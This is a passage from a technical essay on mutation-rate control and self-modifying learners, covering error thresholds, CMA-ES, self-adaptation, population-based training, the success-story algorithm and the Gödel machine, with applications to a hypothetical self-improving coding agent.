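If the best type copies itself twice as fast as the rest and has 1,000 letters, $u$ must stay below $\ln 2/1000$, or about 0.0007. At 0.0006, 55% of its copies are perfect, which gives 1.10 perfect copies for each copy a rival makes, so the type survives. At 0.001, only 37% are perfect, which gives 0.74 perfect copies for each copy a rival makes, and the best type shrinks to a negligible share of the population even though it still copies itself faster than the others.

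That last rate is $1/L$, the standard one for bit strings. It is safe in a population of this kind only if the best type has an advantage of more than $e$, about 2.7. The (1+1) algorithm can use this rate because it keeps the parent and discards any child that scores worse, so the best string survives any number of bad copies.

Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, computed the composition of such a population for strings of 100 letters and a tenfold advantage. As the error rate rose past about 0.023, the population abruptly went from clustering around the best string to spreading almost evenly over all possible strings. They stress that the formula holds only if all other strings are equally bad. In some other cases there is no threshold.

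Real viruses show why that assumption matters. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* (Jain and Krug, 2006) lists mutation rates per genome of 0.0025 for *E. coli* and 6.5 for Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. With $uL = 6.5$, the formula would require the best Qβ sequence to reproduce 665 times as fast as the others. More plausibly, many of its mutations do little harm. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* therefore distinguishes a threshold for keeping an exact sequence from a threshold for keeping the form it produces, which many sequences may share.

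### Self-copying programs in Tierra

The same kind of limit appears in populations of computer programs. Tierra, a system built by the biologist Tom Ray, fills a block of memory with short programs that copy themselves and compete for space and processor time. Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions to make the programs less likely to break under random changes. Each instruction is five bits long, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction.

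Adami's *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* derives the highest mutation rate that a Tierra population can withstand. Mutations in Tierra can occur at any time, so a program that copies itself slowly is exposed to them for longer. On average, a program must finish a copy before it mutates. In Eigen's terms, this means $uL$ must stay below about 1, which is the limit for a best type with an advantage of $e$. The derivation applies to a population under severe strain because parasitic programs have wiped out most of the others.

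Adami then ran 80 populations, each starting from the same program of 82 instructions, and gave extra processor time to programs that evolved the ability to add two numbers. The table shows the number of runs in which programs that could add became dominant within a billion executed instructions. The mutation rate is the number of mutations per memory position per 100 million instructions.

| Mutation rate | Learned to add, of 10 runs | Died out, of 10 runs |
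|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.67 | 7 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 8 | 1 |
| 2.22 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 9 |

Learning was most reliable at a rate of 2.00, just below the rate at which populations began to collapse. With ten runs per rate, the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the rise in reliability and the collapse are both clear. Setting the rate near this optimum is risky, because raising it to 2.50 killed nearly every population.

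### The one-fifth rule

When a parent is a list of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part, mutation can add a small random amount to every number. The quantity to control is then the step size $\sigma$, the typical amount added. In 1973 the engineer Ingo Rechenberg proposed a way to set $\sigma$ without knowing how far away the best solution is.

Suppose the parent has $n$ numbers, with $n$ large, and lies at distance $R$ from the best point, and that the score depends only on this distance. A mutation has one component along the line to the best point, written $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw and negative values point towards the target. The other components are all sideways and add about $n\sigma^2$ to the squared distance. The child's squared distance is therefore about

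$$R^2 + 2R\sigma z + n\sigma^2.$$

The child is closer than its parent if $z < -n\sigma/(2R)$. Let $S = n\sigma/R$ be the step size relative to the distance. The chance of success is then $\Phi(-S/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Small steps succeed almost half the time but gain little, while large ones nearly always overshoot. If the algorithm rejects failures, the average gain per trial, in units of $R/n$, is

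$$S\,\varphi(S/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}S^2\,\Phi(-S/2),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

| Relative step size $S$ | Chance of success | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.14 |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.03 |

The gain is greatest when 27% of trials succeed. Rechenberg also analysed a narrow corridor with a steady slope along it, where the best success rate is $1/(2e)$, or 18%. One in five is a compromise between the two. If more than a fifth of trials succeed, the steps are probably too small and should grow, and if fewer succeed, the steps should shrink.

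A simple version doubles the step size after each success and divides it by $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, after each failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the step size holds steady when one trial in five succeeds. The following run uses invented draws to adjust a single number, which starts at 10 and has a target of 0.

| Trial | Step size | Draw | Candidate | Result | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
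| 1 | 0.50 | −0.8 | 9.60 | kept | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | +0.4 | 10.00 | rejected | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.84 | −1.3 | 8.51 | kept | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.5 | 7.67 | kept | 3.36 |
| 5 | 3.36 | +1.1 | 11.37 | rejected | 2.83 |
| 6 | 2.83 | −0.9 | 5.12 | kept | 5.66 |
| 7 | 5.66 | −0.7 | 1.16 | kept | 11.31 |
| 8 | 11.31 | +0.2 | 3.42 | rejected | 9.51 |
| 9 | 9.51 | −1.6 | −14.06 | rejected | 8.00 |
| 10 | 8.00 | +0.6 | 5.96 | rejected | 6.73 |

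The first step size was far too small for a target ten units away, and the early successes increased it more than twentyfold in seven trials. By then the target was close and the steps were too large. At a step size of 6.73, about 13% of draws would be improvements, so the step size will tend to keep shrinking.

Noise in the scores makes success an unreliable measure of progress. When random error swamps any real difference between parent and child, and the algorithm tests both afresh each time, the child wins half the time whatever the step size. The rule enlarges steps when success is this frequent, so they grow without limit. If the algorithm instead keeps the parent's old score, the parent will be whichever candidate was luckiest, and success becomes rarer over time. The tenth score, for example, has a one in ten chance of beating the previous nine. The rule then shrinks the steps towards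 zero, although the scores have given no information about where the best solution is.

The rule fails on a ridge even when scores are exact. On a path that climbs gently to the east and falls away on both sides 100 times as steeply, a step improves the score only if it heads within about half a degree of due east. Only one random direction in 314 does so, however short the step. Failures outnumber successes by hundreds to one, so the rule keeps shrinking the steps until the search stalls near the start of the climb.

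### CMA-ES: learning the shape as well as the size

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, deals with ridges by learning which directions are worth trying. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed it in the 1990s. In each generation it draws a batch of candidates from a cloud around a central point, ranks them by score, and moves the centre towards the better half. A covariance matrix describes the shape of the cloud. When successful candidates keep appearing in one direction, the algorithm stretches the cloud that way. On a ridge the cloud becomes long and thin, so far more candidates land along the ridge.

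The step size controls the overall scale of the cloud, and the algorithm sets it by looking at how the centre has moved over several generations. Ten unit steps in the same direction cover a distance of ten. Ten steps in random directions cover about 3.2, and ten that alternate back and forth cover none. If the recent path is longer than a random one would be, the steps all point the same way and fewer, larger ones would do. If it is shorter, the centre is jumping back and forth across its target. The update is

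$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c}{d}\left(\frac{\lVert p\rVert}{E} - 1\right)\right),$$

where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the length of the recent path after correcting for the shape of the cloud, $E$ is the length expected from random movement, and $c/d$ sets how fast the step size reacts. With $c/d = 0.2$, a path 20% longer than expected increases the step size by 4%.

CMA-ES is less sensitive to noise than the one-fifth rule because it ranks candidates only within their own batch, so one lucky score can't block all later progress. If noise makes the ranking completely random, the path has about the length expected under random selection, and the step size has no tendency to grow or shrink, but the search makes no progress. Learning the shape of the cloud of candidates also takes more work as the number of variables grows, because the covariance matrix has 55 independent entries for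 ten variables and 500,500 for a thousand.

CMA-ES normally stops when its steps have become too small to matter, for example less than a trillionth of their starting size in every direction, or when the scores have stopped changing. A common test for the second condition compares the best scores of the last $10 + 30n/\lambda$ generations, where $n$ is the number of variables and $\lambda$ is the number of candidates per generation. With ten variables and ten candidates per generation, the algorithm stops if those scores have stayed practically the same for 40 generations.

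CMA-ES can meet either condition without having found a good solution. It stops when further sampling around the same point is unlikely to change anything, whereas Ashby's homeostat stopped when its vital variables were within limits. The cloud may have closed in on a minor peak, and its steps are then too small to escape. The usual response is to restart from a new random point with a wide cloud. In a version that Anne Auger and Hansen published in 2005, each restart also doubles the batch size. Larger batches are slower, but they average over more of the landscape and are less likely to settle on a small local peak. The restarts need their own halting rule, so they continue until the search reaches a target score or uses up its budget.

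Heavy-tailed jumps are the other way out of a local peak, but they seem less useful here than for bit strings. Doerr and colleagues cite a comparison in which a heavy-tailed algorithm did significantly worse than a version of CMA-ES with restarts. They report that this is likely because, with many variables, a long jump in a random direction almost never lands on a good solution.

### Programs with no fixed length

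Programs do not have a fixed number of parts, so a mutation rate of $1/n$ changes each time a program grows. One can measure the distance between two programs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, but Belavkin and colleagues noted in 2012 that if strings may have any length, there may be no best string to measure the distance from. The trading programs in *ELMER* also showed that the amount of text changed is a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

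Heavy-tailed mutation can be applied to any problem where a simple change can be defined. Doerr and colleagues suggest drawing a number from a power law and making that many simple changes. *Towards a Stronger Theory for Permutation-based Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) does this for orderings of a list by shuffling a random subset of the elements, with the subset's size drawn from a power law. The owner of the example coding agent could usually ask for one edit and occasionally for ten. If each edit independently has a 90% chance of leaving the agent working, ten edits have a 35% chance. A language model that plans the ten edits together could do better, provided it makes changes of the size requested.

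The one-fifth rule needs no distance either, since it counts only successes. But the figure of one fifth comes from the geometry of spheres and corridors, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for programs. Noisy tests would also inflate the count of successes. An edit that has no real effect but randomly changes the results of eleven tasks will appear to be an improvement half the time. The rule would then call for larger edits, which would change more results at random and still appear to be improvements about half the time. An owner would have to retest apparent successes before applying the rule.

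The flat-score test and restarts in CMA-ES can also work for agents that are not represented by a fixed list of numbers, although its covariance matrix requires such a list. For example, a system could stop a line of agents whose best score has not changed for 40 generations and restart from an earlier agent.

The error threshold also has a version that doesn't depend on length. Suppose the system retires each agent after it produces $k$ children, and a fraction $v$ of children are viable. A line of agents can last only if $kv$ is greater than 1. With four children each and 20% of them viable, the average is 0.8 viable children per agent, so the line will die out however good its first member was. An archive that never deletes working agents removes this danger, because the system can always produce more children from the same parent.

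## Inherited mutation rates: systems that evolve their own rate of change

The one-fifth rule and CMA-ES use a formula to adjust one step size for the whole search. In self-adaptation, each candidate has its own step size, which its children inherit with small changes, and selection determines which step sizes survive. Beyer and Schwefel (2002) describe self-adaptation as the standard approach in evolution strategies, a family of algorithms, including Rechenberg's, that optimize lists of real numbers.

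### How a good step size spreads

To make a child, the algorithm first mutates the parent's step size $\sigma$, and then uses the new step size to mutate the solution $y$:

$$\sigma' = \sigma\, e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad y_i' = y_i + \sigma' z_i.$$

Each $z$ is a separate standard normal draw, and $\tau$ is a constant, usually about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a solution of $N$ numbers. The step size changes by multiplication because it must stay positive and because the best step size shrinks in proportion to the distance to the optimum.

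Here is one generation with invented random draws. The parent is the point (6, 8), the target is (0, 0), and the parent's step size is 1. Because each point has two coordinates, $\tau$ is 0.71.

| Child | Draw for step size | New step size | Draws for solution | New position | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 2.03 | −1.2, −0.5 | (3.6, 7.0) | 7.8 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.49 | −1.0, −1.3 | (5.5, 7.4) | 9.2 |
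| C | +0.3 | 1.24 | +0.4, −0.9 | (6.5, 6.9) | 9.5 |
| D | +1.4 | 2.69 | +0.8, +0.3 | (8.2, 8.8) | 12.0 |
| E | −0.4 | 0.75 | +0.2, +0.6 | (6.2, 8.5) | 10.5 |

The algorithm keeps A and discards the other children and the parent, so the next five children all start from a step size of 2.03. It never tested whether 2.03 is a better step size than 1. D had an even larger step size, but its random draws moved it in the wrong direction, so its step size was discarded with it. One generation is weak evidence, but over many generations the step sizes that tend to produce good children become common.

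The algorithm must mutate the step size before using it to move the solution. In the reverse order, a successful solution would carry a step size that had played no part in its success, so selecting good solutions would no longer select good step sizes.

Discarding the parent also helps, because a parent that reached a good position by luck could otherwise survive indefinitely with an unsuitable step size. Beyer and Schwefel add that the algorithm needs enough children per survivor. On a simple slope towards one target, the best rate is for 27% of children to improve on their parent, so the algorithm needs about four children for each one it keeps. With fewer children, some survivors will be worse than their parents. Small steps then do the least damage, so selection favours steps that are too small.

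Self-adaptation also produces steps that are too small when an algorithm averages several survivors to make the next parent. Averaging cancels much of the sideways error in the survivors' steps, so the algorithm can use larger ones. According to *An Analysis of σ-SA on Linear Functions* (2006), the best step size in a simple case grows roughly in proportion to the number of parents, while the self-adapted one hardly changes, because selection evaluates each child separately. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) includes self-adaptation as one of nine ways to set the step size, but its default sets it from the path of the search.

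### Mutation rates after a catastrophe

An inherited mutation rate affects an individual's descendants but not its own survival, and the rate spreads if those descendants do well. This is called second-order selection, and it doesn't require an explicit fitness function.

In *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, Bedau and Seymour (1994) simulated agents that search a grid for food. Each agent inherits a table that assigns a move to every situation it can sense. It also inherits a mutation rate, the chance that each entry in a child's table changes at random. Agents reproduce when they have enough food and die when they run out.

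Even when every agent started with a mutation rate of 1, the rates evolved to between 0.001 and 0.01, the same range in which populations with fixed rates had adapted best. When the agents moved at random instead of following their tables, the rates only drifted. Bedau and Seymour then scrambled the tables of an adapted population without changing its mutation rates. The average rate rose sharply, then fell back to about its earlier level.

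Buchanan, Triant and Bedau repeated the idea on a larger scale in *The Flexible Balance of Evolutionary Novelty and Memory*. A cell with food supplied 11 units of energy for every 10 an agent used on a step, so one step off the food wiped out the gain from ten steps on it. The food layout changed every 10,000 time steps, from a solid block to scattered crosses, then to scattered single cells, then back to a block. Half of all children received a slightly altered mutation rate.

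Across 80 runs, each change of layout cut the population to less than a tenth of its previous size. The average mutation rate rose after every change and fell again as the population adapted, moving between roughly 0.05 and 0.10. In control runs, neither killing 90% of the agents at random nor moving the food to new places in the same kind of layout produced the same rise, so the rise came from the need for new behaviour.

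It is less clear whether the agents benefited much from the flexible rate. Among the crosses, populations with evolving rates grew larger than those whose rate stayed at 0.1. Among the single cells they recovered faster but grew no larger, and on the block they did no better. Buchanan and colleagues tried only one fixed rate, so their experiment shows that the evolved rates moved in a sensible direction, but not that they were close to the best ones. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a similar result from Earl and Deem's model of protein evolution, in which selection favoured larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further.

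### Why evolved rates can be far too low

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) compared evolved mutation rates with the best fixed rate. They used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete, as in Tierra. Each program has 100 instructions, and its speed doubles with each rewarded logic function it evolves to compute. They tested 15 fixed rates, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. The best was about 4.64 mutations per program per generation.

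They then let the rate evolve, starting either above or below that value. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best rate and kept falling. In those that started at 0.001, it rose for a while but stayed more than a hundred times lower than the best rate. The table gives final fitness as the number of times it had doubled since the first program.

| Mutation rate | Doublings of fitness |
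|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 48 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 15 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 4 |

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful. Their cost appears at once, while a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to arrive. Suppose that one mutation in ten is fatal and the rest do nothing. At a rate of 4.64, the share of children that escape a fatal mutation is

$$(1 - 0.00464)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

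A rival that never mutates loses no offspring to harmful mutations, so it multiplies 1.59 times as fast as the mutating line. After 20 generations, its descendants outnumber the mutating line's by about 11,000 to one. An Avida population holds 3,600 programs, so the mutating line has almost certainly died out by then unless it gained a beneficial mutation.

Clune and colleagues tested programs with a mutation rate of zero against otherwise identical programs with the best long-term rate. The zero-rate programs eliminated their competitors in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations, but could never improve again. The fixed-rate experiments showed the same conflict between short-term and long-term fitness. The lowest rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and the rate of 4.64 took the lead only after about 230.

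The wait is longest on a rugged landscape, where a program has to get worse before it can get better. To test this, Clune and colleagues built a simple problem with a valley of adjustable width between two good solutions. With no valley or a narrow one, the evolved rates were close to the best and did slightly better than any fixed rate. As the valley widened, a program needed more mutations at once to cross it, so the best rate rose, but the evolved rate fell.

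They also tested whether waiting was the cause. Programs with the best rate for a medium valley, 0.24, competed with programs whose rate was 0.06. When all of them started on the same side, the lower rate took over in 24 of 250 runs. When a single program with the higher rate started on the far side, so its descendants did not have to wait, the lower rate never took over. The decline also reinforces itself, because a lower rate makes the next crossing less likely, which gives an even lower rate more time to spread.

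The two sets of experiments are compatible. After a change of layout, Bedau's agents could gain from many simple changes to their tables, so higher mutation rates brought quick benefits. Clune and colleagues expect rates to rise in a new environment, but only temporarily and perhaps not far enough. In Avida, evolved rates stayed below the best level even when the environment changed periodically or when upward changes in the rate were made more likely than downward ones.

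### Giving high rates longer to prove themselves

Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often beat an evolving one on complex problems, but someone still has to find that rate. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) constructs a problem on which no single rate works, because it requires a high rate in one region and a low rate in another. A fixed low rate leaves the population stuck, while a fixed high rate, or a random mixture of the two, can take exponential time. Self-adaptation solves the problem efficiently. *Selection Hyper-heuristics Can Automatically Adjust the Learning Period* (2026) cites a proof that self-adaptation can also match a more complicated rule for adjusting the rate.

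Comparing mutation rates over a longer period can help selection account for their later effects. Beyer and Schwefel describe nested strategies, in which several populations evolve separately for a set number of generations before an outer loop compares them. This gives a high rate that many generations to produce something useful before a low rate can displace it. They suggest lengthening the period in proportion to the number of rates when there are many to adjust. Each comparison requires a whole run of several populations.

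*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead assigns each mutation rate to a group of solutions and judges it by the best change in that group. Solutions and mutation rates evolve in two separate populations. For example, a low rate might produce ten children, each within 0.1 points of its parent, while a high rate produces nine that are 5 points worse and one that is 3 points better. The low rate has the better average, but the method favors the high rate because it produced the only large improvement.

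This also prevents rates from shrinking to nothing, at least where the score has a slope. For a small step size $\sigma$ on a slope of steepness $g$, the change in score is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma g$. The average change is therefore zero whatever the step size, while the best of ten children improves on its parent by an average of

$$1.54\,\sigma g.$$

A slightly larger step is always better than none. The average result has no such guarantee, and on rugged landscapes it gets worse as steps grow, so judging mutation rates by their average results drives the rate towards zero.

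Kumar and colleagues found that their method beat ordinary self-adaptation on most of their test functions. Its mutation rates stayed close to the best rates found by an exhaustive search that looked 100 generations ahead. It did worse than the one-fifth rule at evolving image classifiers, and it failed on a control task where nearly every attempt scored the same, so it had no basis for choosing between rates.

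The method would require a lot of testing for a coding agent. Ten rates with ten children each require 100 tests per generation, more than the 80 turns allowed for the full run in the earlier example. Noisy tests would also bias the method towards large edits, as they do with the one-fifth rule, so the owner would need to retest each group's best child before using its score to judge the rate.

### A separate rate for each part

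Some parts of a solution can tolerate more change than others, so evolution strategies can give each variable its own inherited step size. They mutate each step size by two factors, one shared by all the step sizes and one specific to that variable. Beyer and Schwefel warn that if the population is small and selection is strong, the search tends to become limited to a few of the variables.

*Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) shows that the need for separate rates depends on the problem. Its method learns a step size for each position. The learned step sizes stayed much the same across positions on OneMax, where every bit counts equally, but differed clearly on LeadingOnes, where a bit counts only if all the earlier ones are right.

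In *Context Matters*, Carvalho, Mégane and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to programs. Their system builds formulas from a grammar, a set of rules for filling in placeholders such as "operator" or "variable". Each formula inherits a separate mutation rate for every kind of placeholder, because replacing an operator can ruin a formula, while replacing a variable may only tune it. All the rates start at 10%, and each one changes by a small random amount every generation. When two formulas combine, the child takes its rates from the fitter parent. Carvalho and colleagues also wrote a second grammar that groups symbols with similar effects under the same placeholder, so that the rates could be more specific.

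Each combination of grammar and mutation method was run 100 times on three problems. On the easiest problem, inherited rates with the original grammar significantly improved results, as did the new grammar with a single fixed rate, but combining inherited rates with the new grammar did not. On a harder formula, that combination beat both methods that used the original grammar. Results for predicting house prices in Boston did not differ significantly.

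The inherited rates could change only slowly. The typical change was at most 0.25 percentage points per generation, so over 100 generations a rate drifting at random would end up about 2.5 points from where it started. Larger changes might have had a larger effect, or made the rates too erratic to be useful. People also had to tune the size of the change for each problem, so inheriting the rates replaced one manually chosen setting with another.

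A coding agent could likewise inherit a low mutation rate for its control flow, where one line can affect every task, and a higher rate for its tools. But selection has little chance to find good rates in a run of 80 children, so the owner would probably do better to set them using records of which edits left agents still working.

### Learning how to learn

Self-adaptation is a simple case of meta-learning, in which an inner process improves at a task while an outer process improves how the inner one learns. The outer process may adjust a single number, such as a step size, or an entire procedure, as in language-model agents that edit their own method of improvement.

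Population-based training applies this to neural networks, which usually learn through many small corrections to their parameters. A hyperparameter is a setting of that process, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train many networks at once, each with its own hyperparameters. At intervals, the method replaces the parameters and hyperparameters of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, then changes the hyperparameters slightly.

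For example, suppose one network has a learning rate of 0.03 and scores 71%, while another has a learning rate of 0.003 and scores 58%. The second copies everything from the first, then changes the learning rate to 0.036 and continues training. If that works well, other networks will later copy the second network. Unlike a child in an evolution strategy, the second network keeps what the first network had learned and trains further.

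The result is a trained network and a schedule of how its hyperparameters changed during training. Jaderberg and colleagues found that such schedules improved final performance in tasks including machine translation and image generation. The schedule can also be useful without the network. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) learns a schedule for how strongly to distort training images at each stage, discards the networks used to learn it, and applies it to larger networks.

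Population-based training favors short-term gains, as the evolution of mutation rates does. It compares networks by their current scores, and lowering the learning rate often raises a network's score immediately but slows its later learning. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this bias can make networks perform worse than those trained with a good hand-designed schedule. Comparing networks less often would give slower strategies more time but leave fewer chances to adjust.

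### Networks that change themselves

In population-based training, a separate program still trains the networks and changes their settings. Some researchers have tried to make the network do this itself. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier attempts. In 2018, Chang and Lipson built a network that predicts its own parameters, in effect copying itself. Errors built up from copy to copy, and after some generations the copies could no longer do the task they had learned.

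In 2022, Irie and colleagues developed a network that changes itself while it works. Its parameters form a matrix $W$. For each input, the matrix produces an answer and also two vectors, $k$ and $q$, and a learning rate $\beta$. Leaving out some details, it then updates itself by

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^\top.$$

If $k$ has length 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the updated matrix responds to $k$ as the old one responded to $q$. The network thus determines which response changes, what it changes to and by how much. It needs no separate optimiser while running, but an ordinary one has to train its starting parameters.

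Pedersen and colleagues dispense with that optimiser too. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the parameters of another network. Theirs, a self-referential graph hypernetwork, reads a diagram of a network's structure and can produce parameters for that network or changes to itself. A generation works as follows:

1. Each parent makes two exact copies of itself.
2. It reads the diagram of its own structure and generates a random change for every adjustable parameter. It also produces mutation rates for the different parts of its structure, and multiplies the changes to each part by that part's rate.
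3. It adds the changes to the copies, including changes to the parameters that will set their own mutation rates.
4. Parents and children each generate a small control network, which attempts the task. The best third become the next parents.

The network must produce one change for each of its adjustable parameters. An ordinary output layer large enough to do this would have more parameters than the number of changes it could produce. Pedersen and colleagues therefore use a final layer of fixed random numbers, which needs no changes.

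They also guard against mutation rates that fall to zero. In most of the tests, each part produces five candidate rates and uses the highest, so all five have to fall before mutation slows down. Even then, a small amount of constant noise remains, so the rates can rise again.

The first test was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500 time steps. After 600 generations the controls switched, so "left" moved the cart right, and after 1,000 they switched back. In all ten runs, the best networks returned to a perfect score after both switches, usually within a few generations. Five other algorithms, including CMA-ES, ordinary self-adaptation and the method of Kumar and colleagues, did not recover consistently. One of them had a nearly perfect score at the end only because it had never adapted to the first switch.

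The hypernetworks also recovered from two changes of controls in all three runs of a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. In a third task, where the controls stayed the same, they had to make a four-legged robot walk. Every run first got stuck at about 1,000 points, which the robot could earn by standing still. The runs later passed 2,000 points, but none came near the maximum of about 4,000 within 1,000 generations. Once a population began to walk, the differences between its members shrank sharply. This could reflect useful fine-tuning or a mutation rate that was becoming too low, and the scores were still rising when the runs ended.

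The pole experiment does not show that inherited mutation rates caused the recovery. The other algorithms changed the control network directly, whereas a single change to the hypernetwork could alter many of the control network's parameters, which may make it easier to reverse a whole behaviour. Testing the same hypernetwork with a fixed mutation rate would separate the two explanations. Pedersen and colleagues also infer the rise and fall of mutation from the distance between individuals, which depends on which individuals survive as well as on how much each child changes.

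Generating changes this way takes far more computation than drawing random numbers, and the hypernetwork grows quickly with the size of the network it controls. The hypernetworks also cannot alter the ordinary code that scores the control networks, sets how many hypernetworks survive and limits the size of each change.

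## The success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine: undoing a change or proving it first

Selection over short periods discards changes whose benefits arrive late. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, developed a method that judges a change by everything that has happened since, including the effects of later changes that it made possible. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) call this method the success-story algorithm in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. It lets a learner change itself freely and later undoes the changes that have not helped. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

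### Undoing changes that have not paid

The learner has one continuous life, timed by a clock that never restarts and keeps running during learning and testing. Before each change to itself, the learner saves whatever it is about to alter on a stack, from which the most recently added item comes off first. At each checkpoint it also adds a tag recording the time and the total reward so far, which is the starting point for judging the changes that follow.

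At the next checkpoint, the algorithm compares the average reward per unit of time since the latest tag with the average since the tag before it, or since the start of the learner's life if there is no earlier tag. If the more recent average is not higher, the algorithm removes the latest tag and restores everything that changed after it. It then makes the same comparison for the next tag down, and stops at the first one that passes. If $R(t)$ is the total reward at time $t$, and $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$ are the times on the surviving tags, the result is always

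$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

Suppose the example coding agent earns a point for each task it solves. It changes its scaffold just after checkpoints at 100, 200 and 300 hours, when it has 10, 30 and 60 points. At 400 hours it has 80.

| Counting from | Points since | Hours since | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 400 | 0.20 |
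| Change A | 70 | 300 | 0.23 |
| Change B | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Change C | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |

Change C fails because 0.20 is less than 0.25, so the agent restores the code it had before C. Change B passes because 0.25 is more than 0.23, and A stays as well.

The poor hours after C still count against B, because B set the stage for C. If the agent had earned only 5 points in those hours, the rate since B would have been 0.175 and the rate since A 0.183. The algorithm would then have undone B too, although the agent earned 0.30 points an hour between B and C, its best rate so far. An edit also gets credit for later improvements it leads to. One that improves an agent's logs but solves no tasks will survive if it leads to a repair before the next checkpoint. If the checkpoint comes first, the algorithm undoes the edit because the reward rate has not risen. Schmidhuber and colleagues found no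 good general rule for how long to wait, but a learner can influence the timing of its own checkpoints.

The algorithm retests surviving changes at every later checkpoint, but a single history isn't enough to separate a change's effect from its circumstances. If the tasks happened to get easier after a useless change, the algorithm would keep it. Rollback also restores only the learner, so a coding agent would get its old code back but not the files that a bad version had deleted.

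### Rollback in a maze

One experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances. The learner searched for programs made from nine instructions, such as "go forward until the left side is free, then turn left". After each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program, so that later searches would try similar programs sooner. The success-story algorithm could undo these changes. The learner had to find the first four goals in each of ten rounds, then the first five in each of the next ten, and so on up to all seven.

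With the learning rate tuned separately for each version, the whole run took 873,000 steps with rollback and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with rollback, compared with 996 without it. Rollback also made large changes safer. The learner with rollback solved every task at all 95 learning rates tested, from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas only small rates worked without it.

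The biggest gain came when the sixth goal appeared. The shortest program for the fifth goal had left the probabilities too specialised for the sixth, which needed a different final instruction, a jump that repeats earlier steps. After a long period with too little reward, the algorithm undid the harmful changes, and the jump became more likely again. The first round with six goals took 85,000 steps instead of 192,000.

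### Changing how often to change

In another experiment, the learner could also modify how it learned. It ran a stream of simple instructions, each chosen with a probability the learner could change. One instruction raised the probability of a selected instruction by 15%. Another ended a series of changes and started the countdown to the next checkpoint. The learner could therefore make further self-modification more or less likely.

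The learner had to compute five formulas, from $x+y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$, with the harder ones phased in as it improved. It mastered the last formula after about 100 million attempts, while random search would have needed about $10^{17}$. It kept about 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes it made to itself. It modified itself much more often soon after the start, and much less often once it had little left to learn. This resembles self-adapting mutation rates, except that the test is reward over a long period. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not run the same learner without rollback, so the gradual introduction of harder formulas may explain much of the speed-up.

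The learner could not alter the stack, the comparison of reward rates or the definition of reward. The algorithm has no halting rule based on success. It runs until the learner's life ends, with no guarantee of how fast the learner will improve.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design in which even the acceptance rule is open to change. The initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a program that learns from rewards. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe

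- what each hardware instruction does to the machine's memory
- which inputs count as rewards, and what actions cost
- what the designer knows or assumes about the environment
- the initial contents of memory, including the software itself
- the utility function, which defines the machine's goal.

The axioms also include standard mathematics and probability theory. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life, $T$:

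$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds.

The proof searcher tests many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those it considers more probable. Each of them can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. A proof can grow only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's current memory, so it never contains an invalid step. The machine switches to the new program when it has a proof of the target theorem:

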